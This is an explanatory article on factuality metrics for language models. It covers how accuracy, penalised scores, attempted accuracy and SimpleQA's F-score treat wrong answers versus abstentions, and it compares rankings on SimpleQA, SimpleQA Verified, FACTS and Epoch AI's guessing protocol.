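# Factuality metrics that separate wrong answers from abstentions

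## How correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions become a score

A factuality metric scores a language model's answers to factual questions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. They can also decline to answer, and in many uses "I don't know" does less harm than an invented date or dosage. The most common metric, accuracy, is the share of questions that a model gets right. Wrong answers and abstentions both add nothing to it, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Since 2024, several benchmarks, rankings and developers have adopted scores that distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, most of them by subtracting points for wrong answers. The size of this penalty strongly affects which model ranks first.

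### Three possible outcomes

A factual question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions, each with a reference answer that researchers compare with a model's response. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a widely used example, SimpleQA, with 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They kept a question only if it had a single answer that would not change over time and a second person, working independently, arrived at the same answer. The questions are deliberately narrow because a chatbot's page-long reply can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and it makes little sense to mark the whole reply right or wrong.

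Even short answers vary in wording, so the grader is usually another language model, which receives the response and the reference answer and assigns a category. For example, one SimpleQA question requires the name of a Dutch player who scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names only Weghorst is correct, with or without the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and so is a response that names both men, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. "I don't know" or a suggestion to search the internet is an abstention, because it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. SimpleQA labels abstentions "not attempted", while other benchmarks use "no answer", "unsure" or "hedging".

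Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each category and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300, though they did not formally study its reliability. Accuracy depends only on which answers the grader marks correct. When wrong answers lose points, the score also depends on how the grader separates wrong answers from abstentions, and a grader that counts a hedged wrong answer as an abstention inflates the model's score.

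### Four measures, two rankings

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, face the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 13 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 42% |
| Error rate: wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 13% |
| Attempted accuracy: correct ÷ questions answered | 56% | 76% |
| Net score: (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 10% | 29% |

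A leads by eight points on accuracy and trails on the other three measures. Both rankings are valid. They differ in how heavily they penalize A's 27 additional wrong answers, and accuracy applies no penalty.

Accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so guessing always raises a model's expected accuracy. Suppose B stopped abstaining and guessed on its 45 remaining questions. If nine guesses were right, B would have 51 correct answers and overtake A. The other 36 would raise its wrong answers from 13 to 49 without lowering its accuracy, but its net score would fall from 29 to 2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance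 of being right.

They also report results for two real OpenAI models that behave much like A and B. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini is 4.6 points ahead on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini is more than 50 points ahead on net score, at −4.8 against −56.2.

### The penalty and the confidence threshold

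Accuracy and net score are two cases of one formula. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, where L is the error penalty and can be any number from zero up. Over a whole benchmark, with both quantities as shares of all questions,

score = correct − L × wrong.

Setting L = 0 gives accuracy and L = 1 gives the net score.

The penalty also fixes when a model should answer. Take a model whose best answer has probability p of being right. If it answers, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when

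p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to p > L/(1 + L).

The last fraction is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), which is the threshold expressed as odds. At L = 3, three right answers offset one wrong answer.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Score of A (per 100 questions) | Score of B (per 100 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
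| 0 | 0 | 50 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −70 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −310 | −75 |

At a penalty of 3, A would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, and at 9 so would B. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) states that a model beats blanket abstention exactly when its accuracy on attempted questions exceeds t. A's 56% is above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1 but below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3. B's 76% is just above 75% but below the 90% required at a penalty of 9. None of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 came near 90%. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right on 47% of its attempts, so all eight score below zero even at L = 1.

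A total can be positive even if some of the answers were not worth giving. A's 90 answers very probably included some with less than an even chance of being correct, and A would have scored more than 10 at L = 1 by withholding those. The threshold applies to each question separately, and the total shows only whether the answers raised the score overall.

L has to be chosen separately for each use, because it represents the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so that answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 80% confidence, the level it calls for in an assistant for a company's knowledge base. Ravikumar would prefer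 that benchmarks publish scores for a range of penalties and let readers pick the one that fits how harmful a wrong answer would be in their own use. The derivation also assumes that the model is given L. Most prompts do not state it, and the score then reflects how cautious the model already was.

### Paying for abstentions, and Chow's reject rule

Some scoring schemes reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors, giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the two approaches are the same rule on different scales. Subtracting t from all three values gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, and dividing those by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Neither step changes the ranking of the models or the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

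The invented models confirm it. With 0.75 points for each abstention, A collects 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 57.5 points and B collects 42 + 0.75 × 45 = 75.75, while a model that abstains throughout collects 75. Subtracting 75 and dividing by 0.25 gives −70 and 3, the figures in the table for L = 3. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the intermediate version, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. Ravikumar extends the equivalence to any three rewards, as long as a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention at least as much as an error. The threshold is then

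t = (abstention − wrong) ÷ (correct − wrong).

So two schemes that look different may create identical incentives, but their raw scores can't be compared directly. B's scores of 75.75 and 3 look like a respectable exam grade and a failure, though they describe the same performance at the same stakes.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the rule for pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs into classes and may reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, restate the model. Errors and rejections each have a penalty, and the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected penalty for classifying exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a rejection, the system should reject when 1 − p is greater than r, or when p is less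 than 1 − r, so the threshold t is 1 − r.

Chow's result holds for a system that has the true probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, as a language model's normally do. The threshold marks where a model with accurate estimates should stop answering, and a model that applies it to inaccurate estimates may do much worse.

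### Why attempted accuracy fails on its own

Attempted accuracy does not fall when a model abstains, and it requires no choice of penalty, but it is very easy to game. Suppose model C correctly answers the one question it is most confident about and abstains on the other 99. Its attempted accuracy is 100%, well above B's 76%. If C abstains on that question too, its attempted accuracy is undefined, because the denominator is the number of questions answered, which is now zero.

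An answer that is less likely to be right than the model's current average lowers attempted accuracy on average, even if most users would want it. Suppose C adds ten answers, each with a 90% chance of being right. On average it will then have 10 correct answers and 1 wrong one. Its attempted accuracy drops from 100% to 91%, while its net score rises from 1 to 9.

Attempted accuracy therefore needs a companion, usually coverage, the share of questions that the model answered. The penalised score already contains both. An identity that Terven and colleagues give becomes, on the scale where a correct answer earns 1,

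score = coverage × (attempted accuracy − t) ÷ (1 − t).

For B at L = 1, this is 0.55 × (0.764 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.29, the same net score as before. A model's score is proportional to how often it answers and to how far its attempted accuracy exceeds the threshold. SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy and attempted accuracy differently, which creates different incentives.

A penalty does not entirely remove the advantage of abstaining. At L = 9, C's single correct answer gives it 1 point, more than A or B. Ravikumar accepts that ranking an abstaining system first can be right as decision theory, but calls such a ranking useless as a signal of capability. The abstention rate should therefore be reported beside the score.

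### The break-even penalty

Because the score is correct − L × wrong, each model traces a straight line as L grows. The line starts at the model's accuracy and falls at a rate equal to its error rate. For the invented pair the lines are 50 − 40L and 42 − 13L, and they meet where

L = (50 − 42) ÷ (40 − 13) = 8/27 ≈ 0.30.

This is the break-even penalty, below which A scores higher and above which B does. Someone who thinks the harm of a wrong answer is less than three tenths of the benefit of a right one should prefer A, and others should prefer B.

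The figure has a second reading. A gives 35 more answers than B, and has 8 more correct and 27 more wrong. Only 8/35 of that surplus, about 23%, is correct, and 23% is exactly the confidence threshold that belongs to a penalty of 8/27. Choosing between A and B amounts to deciding whether additional answers of that quality are worth having. (The two models need not know the same facts, so the 35 are a difference in totals and not a particular set of questions.)

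A positive penalty L can reverse the ranking of two models only if the more accurate one also makes more errors. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, rescored four sets of published results in this way and found eight pairs of models that change places at penalties below 2.3. They highlight two reversals, one at 0.041 and one at 0.834, where a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39%. The break-even penalty for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is about 0.08, so almost any penalty for errors reverses their order.

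The order of other pairs depends far more on the penalty. Ravikumar rescored the 2024 SimpleQA results at penalties of 1 and 2. At 1, o1-preview comes first with −5.4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is fourth with −13.6. At 2, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first with −32.9, and o1-preview drops to fifth with −53.5. The two models tie at a penalty of 1.28, which is the gap in their correct answers (37.0 points) divided by the gap in their wrong answers (28.8 points). Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on three quarters of the questions and answered 5.7% of all questions correctly, against 42.7% for o1-preview. The order deserves little weight when every model scores below zero, because a model that abstained on every question would score zero and rank first.

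### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. A calibrated model may still know little. In Ravikumar's example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is calibrated, while one that is right 70% of the time and always states 95% is not. Calibration also doesn't show whether a model abstains well. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. To abstain well, a model must give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, which the calibrated model that always states 50% cannot do, and then withhold answers below the threshold.

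A model can have useful information about its own confidence and still fail to act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told a range of models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and found that they almost never abstained, even where the threshold called for it on most questions. On a set of very hard academic questions, at penalties of 10 and above, the researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, and the losses shrank for all ten models they list. The stated confidences were often far too high, so poor calibration explains part of the losses, but the models also ignored the information they had. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that models do act on their confidence. In four models, confidence predicted which questions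 the model would decline, and predicted it better once the researchers had corrected the confidence figures for miscalibration. Both findings can be true, because a model may abstain more readily when it is less sure and still keep the same cut-off whatever the penalty for an error.

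## SimpleQA: three grades and a combined score

OpenAI released SimpleQA on October 30, 2024, to test whether language models "know what they know". Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about. The benchmark therefore gives abstentions their own grade. It also combines the three grades into one number, the F-score, which discourages guessing much less than it appears to.

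### Writing and checking the questions

OpenAI hired people ("AI trainers") to browse the web and write questions, each with a short answer and a link to a page supporting it. They had to word each question so that it had only one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". A question about a television character's partner had to name the season. Every question also had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023.

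The trainers saw four responses from OpenAI models to each question and could keep it only if at least one was wrong. For most of the project, all four came from versions of GPT-4, but later one came from the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions. Because of this filter, SimpleQA is harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, and a model that fails 60% of it may fail far less often in everyday use. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, in case the filter had picked out questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models, and the Claude models did poorly too.

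Even when a second trainer independently gave the same answer, Wei and colleagues dropped the question if that trainer thought the answer disputable or likely to change, or if all the sources came from a single website. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and 944 of those answers matched. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the grader and 13 were mistakes by the third trainer, such as giving a year where the question asked for a month and year. The other 28 were due to faulty questions, which led to the estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is defective. Even a model that knew everything would therefore probably score around 97%. One type of faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014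 and 2015.

### How the grader treats hedging

The grader's instructions include sample responses to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reference answer is Malia and Sasha.

| Response, paraphrased | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
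| Possibly James, but please check | Incorrect |
| I can't say without searching the web, but there are two | Not attempted |
| I don't know the names, but there are three | Incorrect |

Hedging does not change the grade of a complete answer, right or wrong, so an unsure model can improve its grade only by withholding the doubtful claim. Kalai and colleagues call the three-way split deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

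The grading instructions leave a small loophole for numerical answers. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, they count 124,000 as correct and 100,000 as incorrect, but "around 100,000" as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Adding "around" therefore turns an error into an abstention, which doesn't change accuracy but raises any score that penalizes errors.

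### The F-score and its moving threshold

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. With c correct and i wrong answers out of N questions, accuracy is c/N and attempted accuracy is c/(c + i), and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2c ÷ (N + c + i).

Of the previous section's invented models, A (50 right, 40 wrong) gets 100/190, or 53%, and B (42 right, 13 wrong) gets 84/155, or 54%. B leads by less than two points, compared with 19 on the net score.

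Wei and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model that answers every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts reaches the same F-score with only 19% of all questions correct. Per 100 questions, the second model gives 11 fewer right answers and about 65 fewer wrong ones.

The formula also determines when a guess pays. Suppose a model replaces one abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right. The numerator rises by 2p on average, and the denominator rises by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong. The expected score becomes

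(2c + 2p) ÷ (N + c + i + 1),

which is higher than before exactly when 2p is greater than F, or

p > F/2.

A model with an F-score of 0.6 therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right. A guess with a 31% chance raises its expected F-score but lowers its net score by an average of 0.38 points. The threshold t rises with the model's F-score F, and converting it to a penalty with L = t/(1 − t) gives L = F/(2 − F).

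| F-score | Guess when confidence exceeds | Equivalent error penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The last column also applies to comparisons between models. Rearranging the formula shows that one model has a higher F-score than another exactly when it scores higher with a penalty of F/(2 − F) for wrong answers, where F is either model's F-score. The F-score is therefore a penalised score whose penalty depends on how good the models are. The penalty is always below 1 for an imperfect model and close to 0 for a weak one. This is awkward because weak models have the most answers they should withhold.

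Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, had proved the corresponding result for classifiers, programs that decide whether a label applies to an item. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes the F-score is half the best achievable F-score, so it never exceeds 50%. They drew two uncomfortable consequences. First, the right decision about one item depends on the other items in the batch. A label with a 10% chance of being correct is worth applying if it is the most probable in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other label has a 50% chance. Second, a classifier that can't distinguish good guesses from bad ones does best by applying the label to everything.

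The second consequence also applies to SimpleQA. Suppose each of a model's answers has the same 5% chance of being right, so the model has no basis for choosing which questions to skip. On a set of 100 questions, its expected F-score is about 5% if it answers them all and about 3.3% if it answers only half. The model therefore gets its highest expected score by never abstaining, even though about 95% of its answers will be wrong.

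### What SimpleQA's authors proposed instead

Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and credit Adam Kalai, later the first author of the 2026 *Nature* article, with pointing it out. In an appendix, they prove that a guess with a more than 50% chance of being right always raises the F-score. The proof is sound, but 50% is the highest the threshold can be, and it was much lower for every model they tested. It was about 22% for o1-preview, which had the best F-score of 2024, at 44.8.

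As an alternative to the F-score, the SimpleQA paper offers an average score with a fixed penalty for errors. The paper describes this score as free of the F-score's loophole, but each use requires a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of penalty. It gives 9 as an example but does not report any model's score with that penalty. The final column of its results table shows the F-score.

Microsoft soon ran into the problem when it trained phi-4, a small model, to decline questions it was likely to get wrong (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). The team ran the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. They then trained it on the correct answer where it was usually right and on a refusal where it was usually wrong. They also added unanswerable variants of the questions, each paired with a refusal. During this training, phi-4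 declined more and more SimpleQA questions, and its F-score fell. It finished at 3.0, below its predecessor phi-3 at 7.6 and Qwen 2.5 14B, a comparable model from Alibaba, at 5.4. Before the training, phi-4 had scored higher than the Qwen model.

Abdin and colleagues explain the drop with invented round numbers. A model that always guesses, with 6% right and 94% wrong, has an F-score of 6%. If training changes this to 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% refused, the F-score is 6/106, or about 5.7%. The model now gives three fewer right answers and 91 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, yet its score is lower. At this level the F-score is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.03 per wrong answer, and the change would raise the score only if the penalty were above 3/91, or about 0.033. They kept the training anyway, saying that they had put the user's experience ahead of the benchmark, but they had to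 explain a poor figure in their main results table.

### The 2024 results

The first results already contained several pairs of models whose order depends on the measure. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Attempted accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 |
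| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 22.9 | 9.2 |

(Wei and colleagues print an attempted accuracy of 38.0 for GPT-4o. That must be a slip, because their own counts give 38.6, and a mean of 38.2 and 38.0 could not be 38.4.)

GPT-4o-mini has higher accuracy than o1-mini but a lower F-score. The accuracy gap is only half a point, or about 22 questions, and may be chance. GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong answers is 27 points higher, a gap too large to be chance. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini, which spends time reasoning before it replies, may use that time to recognize what it doesn't know.

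Claude 3 Sonnet is a more striking case. It answered a third fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini, but its rate of wrong answers was 71 percentage points lower. Its F-score was only 0.6 points higher, while its net score was 68 points higher. The F-score does reverse the accuracy ranking here, but it gives nearly the same score to two models that behave very differently.

Accuracy and the F-score both rank GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only attempted accuracy ranks Claude higher. The break-even penalty, at which the two models tie, is about 0.38 points per wrong answer if a right answer earns one point. F-scores in the high thirties correspond to a penalty of about 0.2, so GPT-4o stays ahead on that metric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good.

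### Scores in 2026

Without web search, the best models now answer roughly seven in ten SimpleQA questions correctly. When Kalai and colleagues reran the test in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got 49% each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%. In the same month, the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, listed 74.0 for Baidu's own model, 69.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, 51.3 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 28.0 for DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking. The two sets of figures broadly agree where they overlap. The small differences could come from the settings or from the metric, which Baidu's table doesn't specify beyond the label "SimpleQA".

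Web search changes what the test measures. OpenAI ran the original 2024 comparison without browsing, so models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Trainers wrote every question from a web page, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a model that can search mainly has to find the right page and copy the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that some models come close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. It doesn't explain how, but they likely used search, because the figures from February 2026 are far lower. A model that accurate has little reason to abstain, so grading wrong answers and abstentions separately adds little information.

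### From three grades to one number

Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy is often SimpleQA's headline metric "despite its authors' intentions", and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. The original description of the ideal model makes those intentions clear enough. But Wei and colleagues also wanted a single number, which they considered very useful even if imperfect, and on the day of release OpenAI summed up the benchmark's difficulty by saying that GPT-4o scored below 40%.

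A reader who saw "38%" for GPT-4o could not tell whether it was accuracy, attempted accuracy or F-score. That shorthand made little difference, because the three are equal when a model answers every question and GPT-4o abstained on only 1%. It is misleading for models that abstain often. For example, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but a lower F-score, about 21 compared with 23, calculated from the results that Kalai and colleagues report. Replacing the F-score with accuracy therefore removes even the weak discouragement of guessing that SimpleQA had.

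The format of results tables is probably another reason developers often report only accuracy. They compare models across many benchmarks in tables with one row per benchmark and one number per cell. Phi-4's main table has 13 rows and ERNIE 5.0's has 21, and most of the other benchmarks have no separate grade for abstentions, so a row with three shares in each cell would not fit. OpenAI observes that when developers average dozens of evaluations, they usually keep only accuracy. Software that reports more is already available. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a ready-made version of the test in a UK government software library, returns all three shares as well as attempted accuracy and the F-score. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which uses a later 1,000-question revision of the benchmark, can legitimately report accuracy alone because it tells the models that wrong answers carry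 no penalty and asks for their best guess.

Without such an instruction, a single figure doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, as SimpleQA was meant to do. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* cites its SimpleQA score of 74.0 as a sign that the final stage of training improved both factual recall and "answer calibration". If that score is an accuracy, the other 26% of responses could be errors, abstentions or any mixture. If it is an F-score, it could come from 74 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, but 65 right, 11 wrong and 24 abstentions would give almost the same score.

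## SimpleQA Verified, FACTS and Epoch AI: three grades with accuracy in front

Google has released two successors to SimpleQA, and the graders for both record abstentions separately. SimpleQA Verified (September 2025) keeps the F-score as its headline metric, while FACTS Parametric (December 2025) uses accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SimpleQA Verified independently, also uses accuracy. Since August 2026 it has told every model to guess, so that differences in how often models abstain no longer affect the score.

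### What Google repaired in SimpleQA

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. Many of the originals were near-copies of each other, and 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team kept one question per source page, which left 3,095, and then removed close duplicates, which left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because their source websites restrict how AI companies may use their pages. Balancing the topics and answer types (a third of SimpleQA's questions ask for a date) brought the set down to 1,218. The team then checked the answers against several sources, corrected some and removed questions whose sources disagreed. Finally, they discarded 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly.

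The last two steps moved scores in opposite directions. The F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as the team corrected the answers, then fell to 55.6 when the team removed the easy questions, close to its 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. Models on average also scored about the same on both versions, but GPT-4o and two Claude models did significantly worse on the new one. The team had used three models, including GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model, to select hard questions, which may explain part of the drop.

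The grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with revised instructions. Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in the old instructions by grading each response ten times and reading those whose grades varied most. Many were approximate numbers or soft refusals, such as a reply that a television series never gives the exact figure. Numerical reference answers now come with an acceptable range. For a question about 8,282 United Nations volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct, including 8,333, which was wrong under the old rules.

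A response that lists several candidates now counts as an abstention unless it settles on one, so listing guesses can't earn a point but also avoids any penalty for errors. The loophole for "around 100,000" remains.

The choice of metric matters most for models that often abstain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 abstained on 64.5% of the questions. Among the 13 models in Haas and colleagues' results, it ranks ninth on accuracy (19.2%), seventh on F-score (28.3) and second on attempted accuracy (54.1%). It ranks fourth on net score, calculated from the same results.

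Google itself sometimes reports accuracy instead of the F-score. Google DeepMind's blog post *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes the company's progress on SimpleQA Verified as a rise in accuracy from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of metric makes little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which abstained on only 1.1% of the questions in the original tests, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy is nine points below its F-score.

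### FACTS Parametric: o3 against GPT-5

The same post introduced the FACTS leaderboard, a set of four benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its Parametric part, which tests what a model can recall without searching. It has 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Half are private, and all cover subjects that many users have shown interest in. Every answer appears in Wikipedia. The team kept only questions that five openly downloadable models had all failed, and three people checked each one.

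The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can assign four grades: correct, incorrect, not attempted and unknown. "Unknown" means the grader is uncertain whether a response matches the reference answer, so it is not an abstention. The team samples three grades for each response and averages them. Accuracy is the primary metric. The secondary metrics are the hedging rate (the share of abstentions), attempted accuracy and the F-score.

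Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy rewards guessing while attempted accuracy encourages hedging, and they illustrate the trade-off with two OpenAI models. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures, with "unknown" responses counted as wrong.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 55.7% | o3 |
| Hedging rate | 1.9% | 13.3% | – |
| Attempted accuracy | 58.2% | 64.3% | GPT-5 |
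| F-score | 57.6 | 59.7 | GPT-5 |
| Wrong answers | 41.1% | 31.0% | GPT-5 |
| Net score | 15.9 | 24.7 | GPT-5 |

o3's lead on accuracy is smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points for each model. GPT-5's advantage in wrong answers is ten points. Per 100 questions, o3 gives about 11 more answers than GPT-5 but only about one more correct answer. The break-even penalty is 0.13, so GPT-5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right one does good.

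There is still a reasonable case for putting accuracy first, because it is the measure shared by the four benchmarks that the main leaderboard averages. Two of them ask for longer responses, where a model can avoid errors by saying very little. In the part that tests summaries of documents, for instance, "wind energy is good because it is renewable" contains nothing false but is nearly useless. Cheng and colleagues therefore count evasive responses as inaccurate. If models were ranked by attempted accuracy, a model could also improve its rank by saying very little.

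Accuracy also ranks some models sensibly where attempted accuracy doesn't. On FACTS Search, where models can look things up, Claude Opus 4.5 has slightly higher attempted accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro (88.2% against 87.6%). But Gemini answers 83.8% of all questions correctly and Claude 73.2%, while their rates of wrong answers differ by only about two points. Claude would score higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than five times the credit for a right one.

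Claude Opus 4.1 answered 33.2% of the Parametric questions correctly, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 30.5% correctly. Between the two models, abstentions fell from 29.9% to 14.0% and wrong answers rose from 36.9% to 55.5%. The main leaderboard gives only accuracy for each part, so a reader would see the drop of less than three points but not the much larger rise in wrong answers.

Counting abstentions as errors can also distort claims about progress. Google DeepMind reported that the error rate on FACTS Search fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. That matches the fall in the share of questions not answered correctly, including abstentions, from 36.1% to 16.2%. Wrong answers alone fell by about half, from 23.5% to 11.8%. The improvement is large either way, but part of the reported reduction in errors is a reduction in abstentions.

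Google's models lead the ranking that Google designed. Hacks/Hackers, a journalists' group, advises caution for this reason in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, but credits the team for its private question set and detailed documentation. Gemini 3 Pro leads the Parametric results on accuracy (76.4%), F-score (77.0) and attempted accuracy (77.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro is second on all three, so Google's lead doesn't depend on the choice of accuracy as the ranking metric. The Gemini grader doesn't seem to be responsible either, because a panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same relative ranking.

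The selection of questions is harder to rule out. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers using search, and the team kept only questions for which Wikipedia supported the draft. This may favor facts that Gemini models handle well, even though people checked the answers afterwards. By March 2026 another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had taken the lead with 78.9% on the Parametric part, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

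### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified partly to supply scores for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it should capture a broad underlying ability, which is distinct from a model's readiness to say "I don't know."

Until August 2026, Epoch AI gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku's accuracy therefore could not exceed 18%, or Sonnet's 36%, however much they knew. An index that used those scores would have counted abstentions as a lack of knowledge.

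On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding a short instruction after each question. The instruction calls the exercise "a guessing game, not a test", says there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and asks for a single best guess. It adds that an uncertain guess is far more useful than "I don't know". Epoch AI chose the wording after testing nine candidates and the bare question on all 1,000 questions with 12 models. Among the models it re-evaluated, abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired the scores it had measured without the instruction.

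Epoch AI uses Google's grading prompt but reports accuracy instead of the F-score, because accuracy is easier to interpret. An accuracy of 40% means the model got 400 of the 1,000 questions right, whereas an F-score of 40 doesn't correspond to a specific number of correct answers.

The stronger argument for the protocol starts from a simple identity:

accuracy = share of questions attempted × attempted accuracy.

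If models attempt different shares of the questions, accuracy mixes knowledge with willingness to answer. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of the questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.8%. But Claude abstained on 64.5% of the questions, and it would have matched Gemini if it had guessed on all of those and got 13% of them right. Nobody can tell from the published figures which model knows more.

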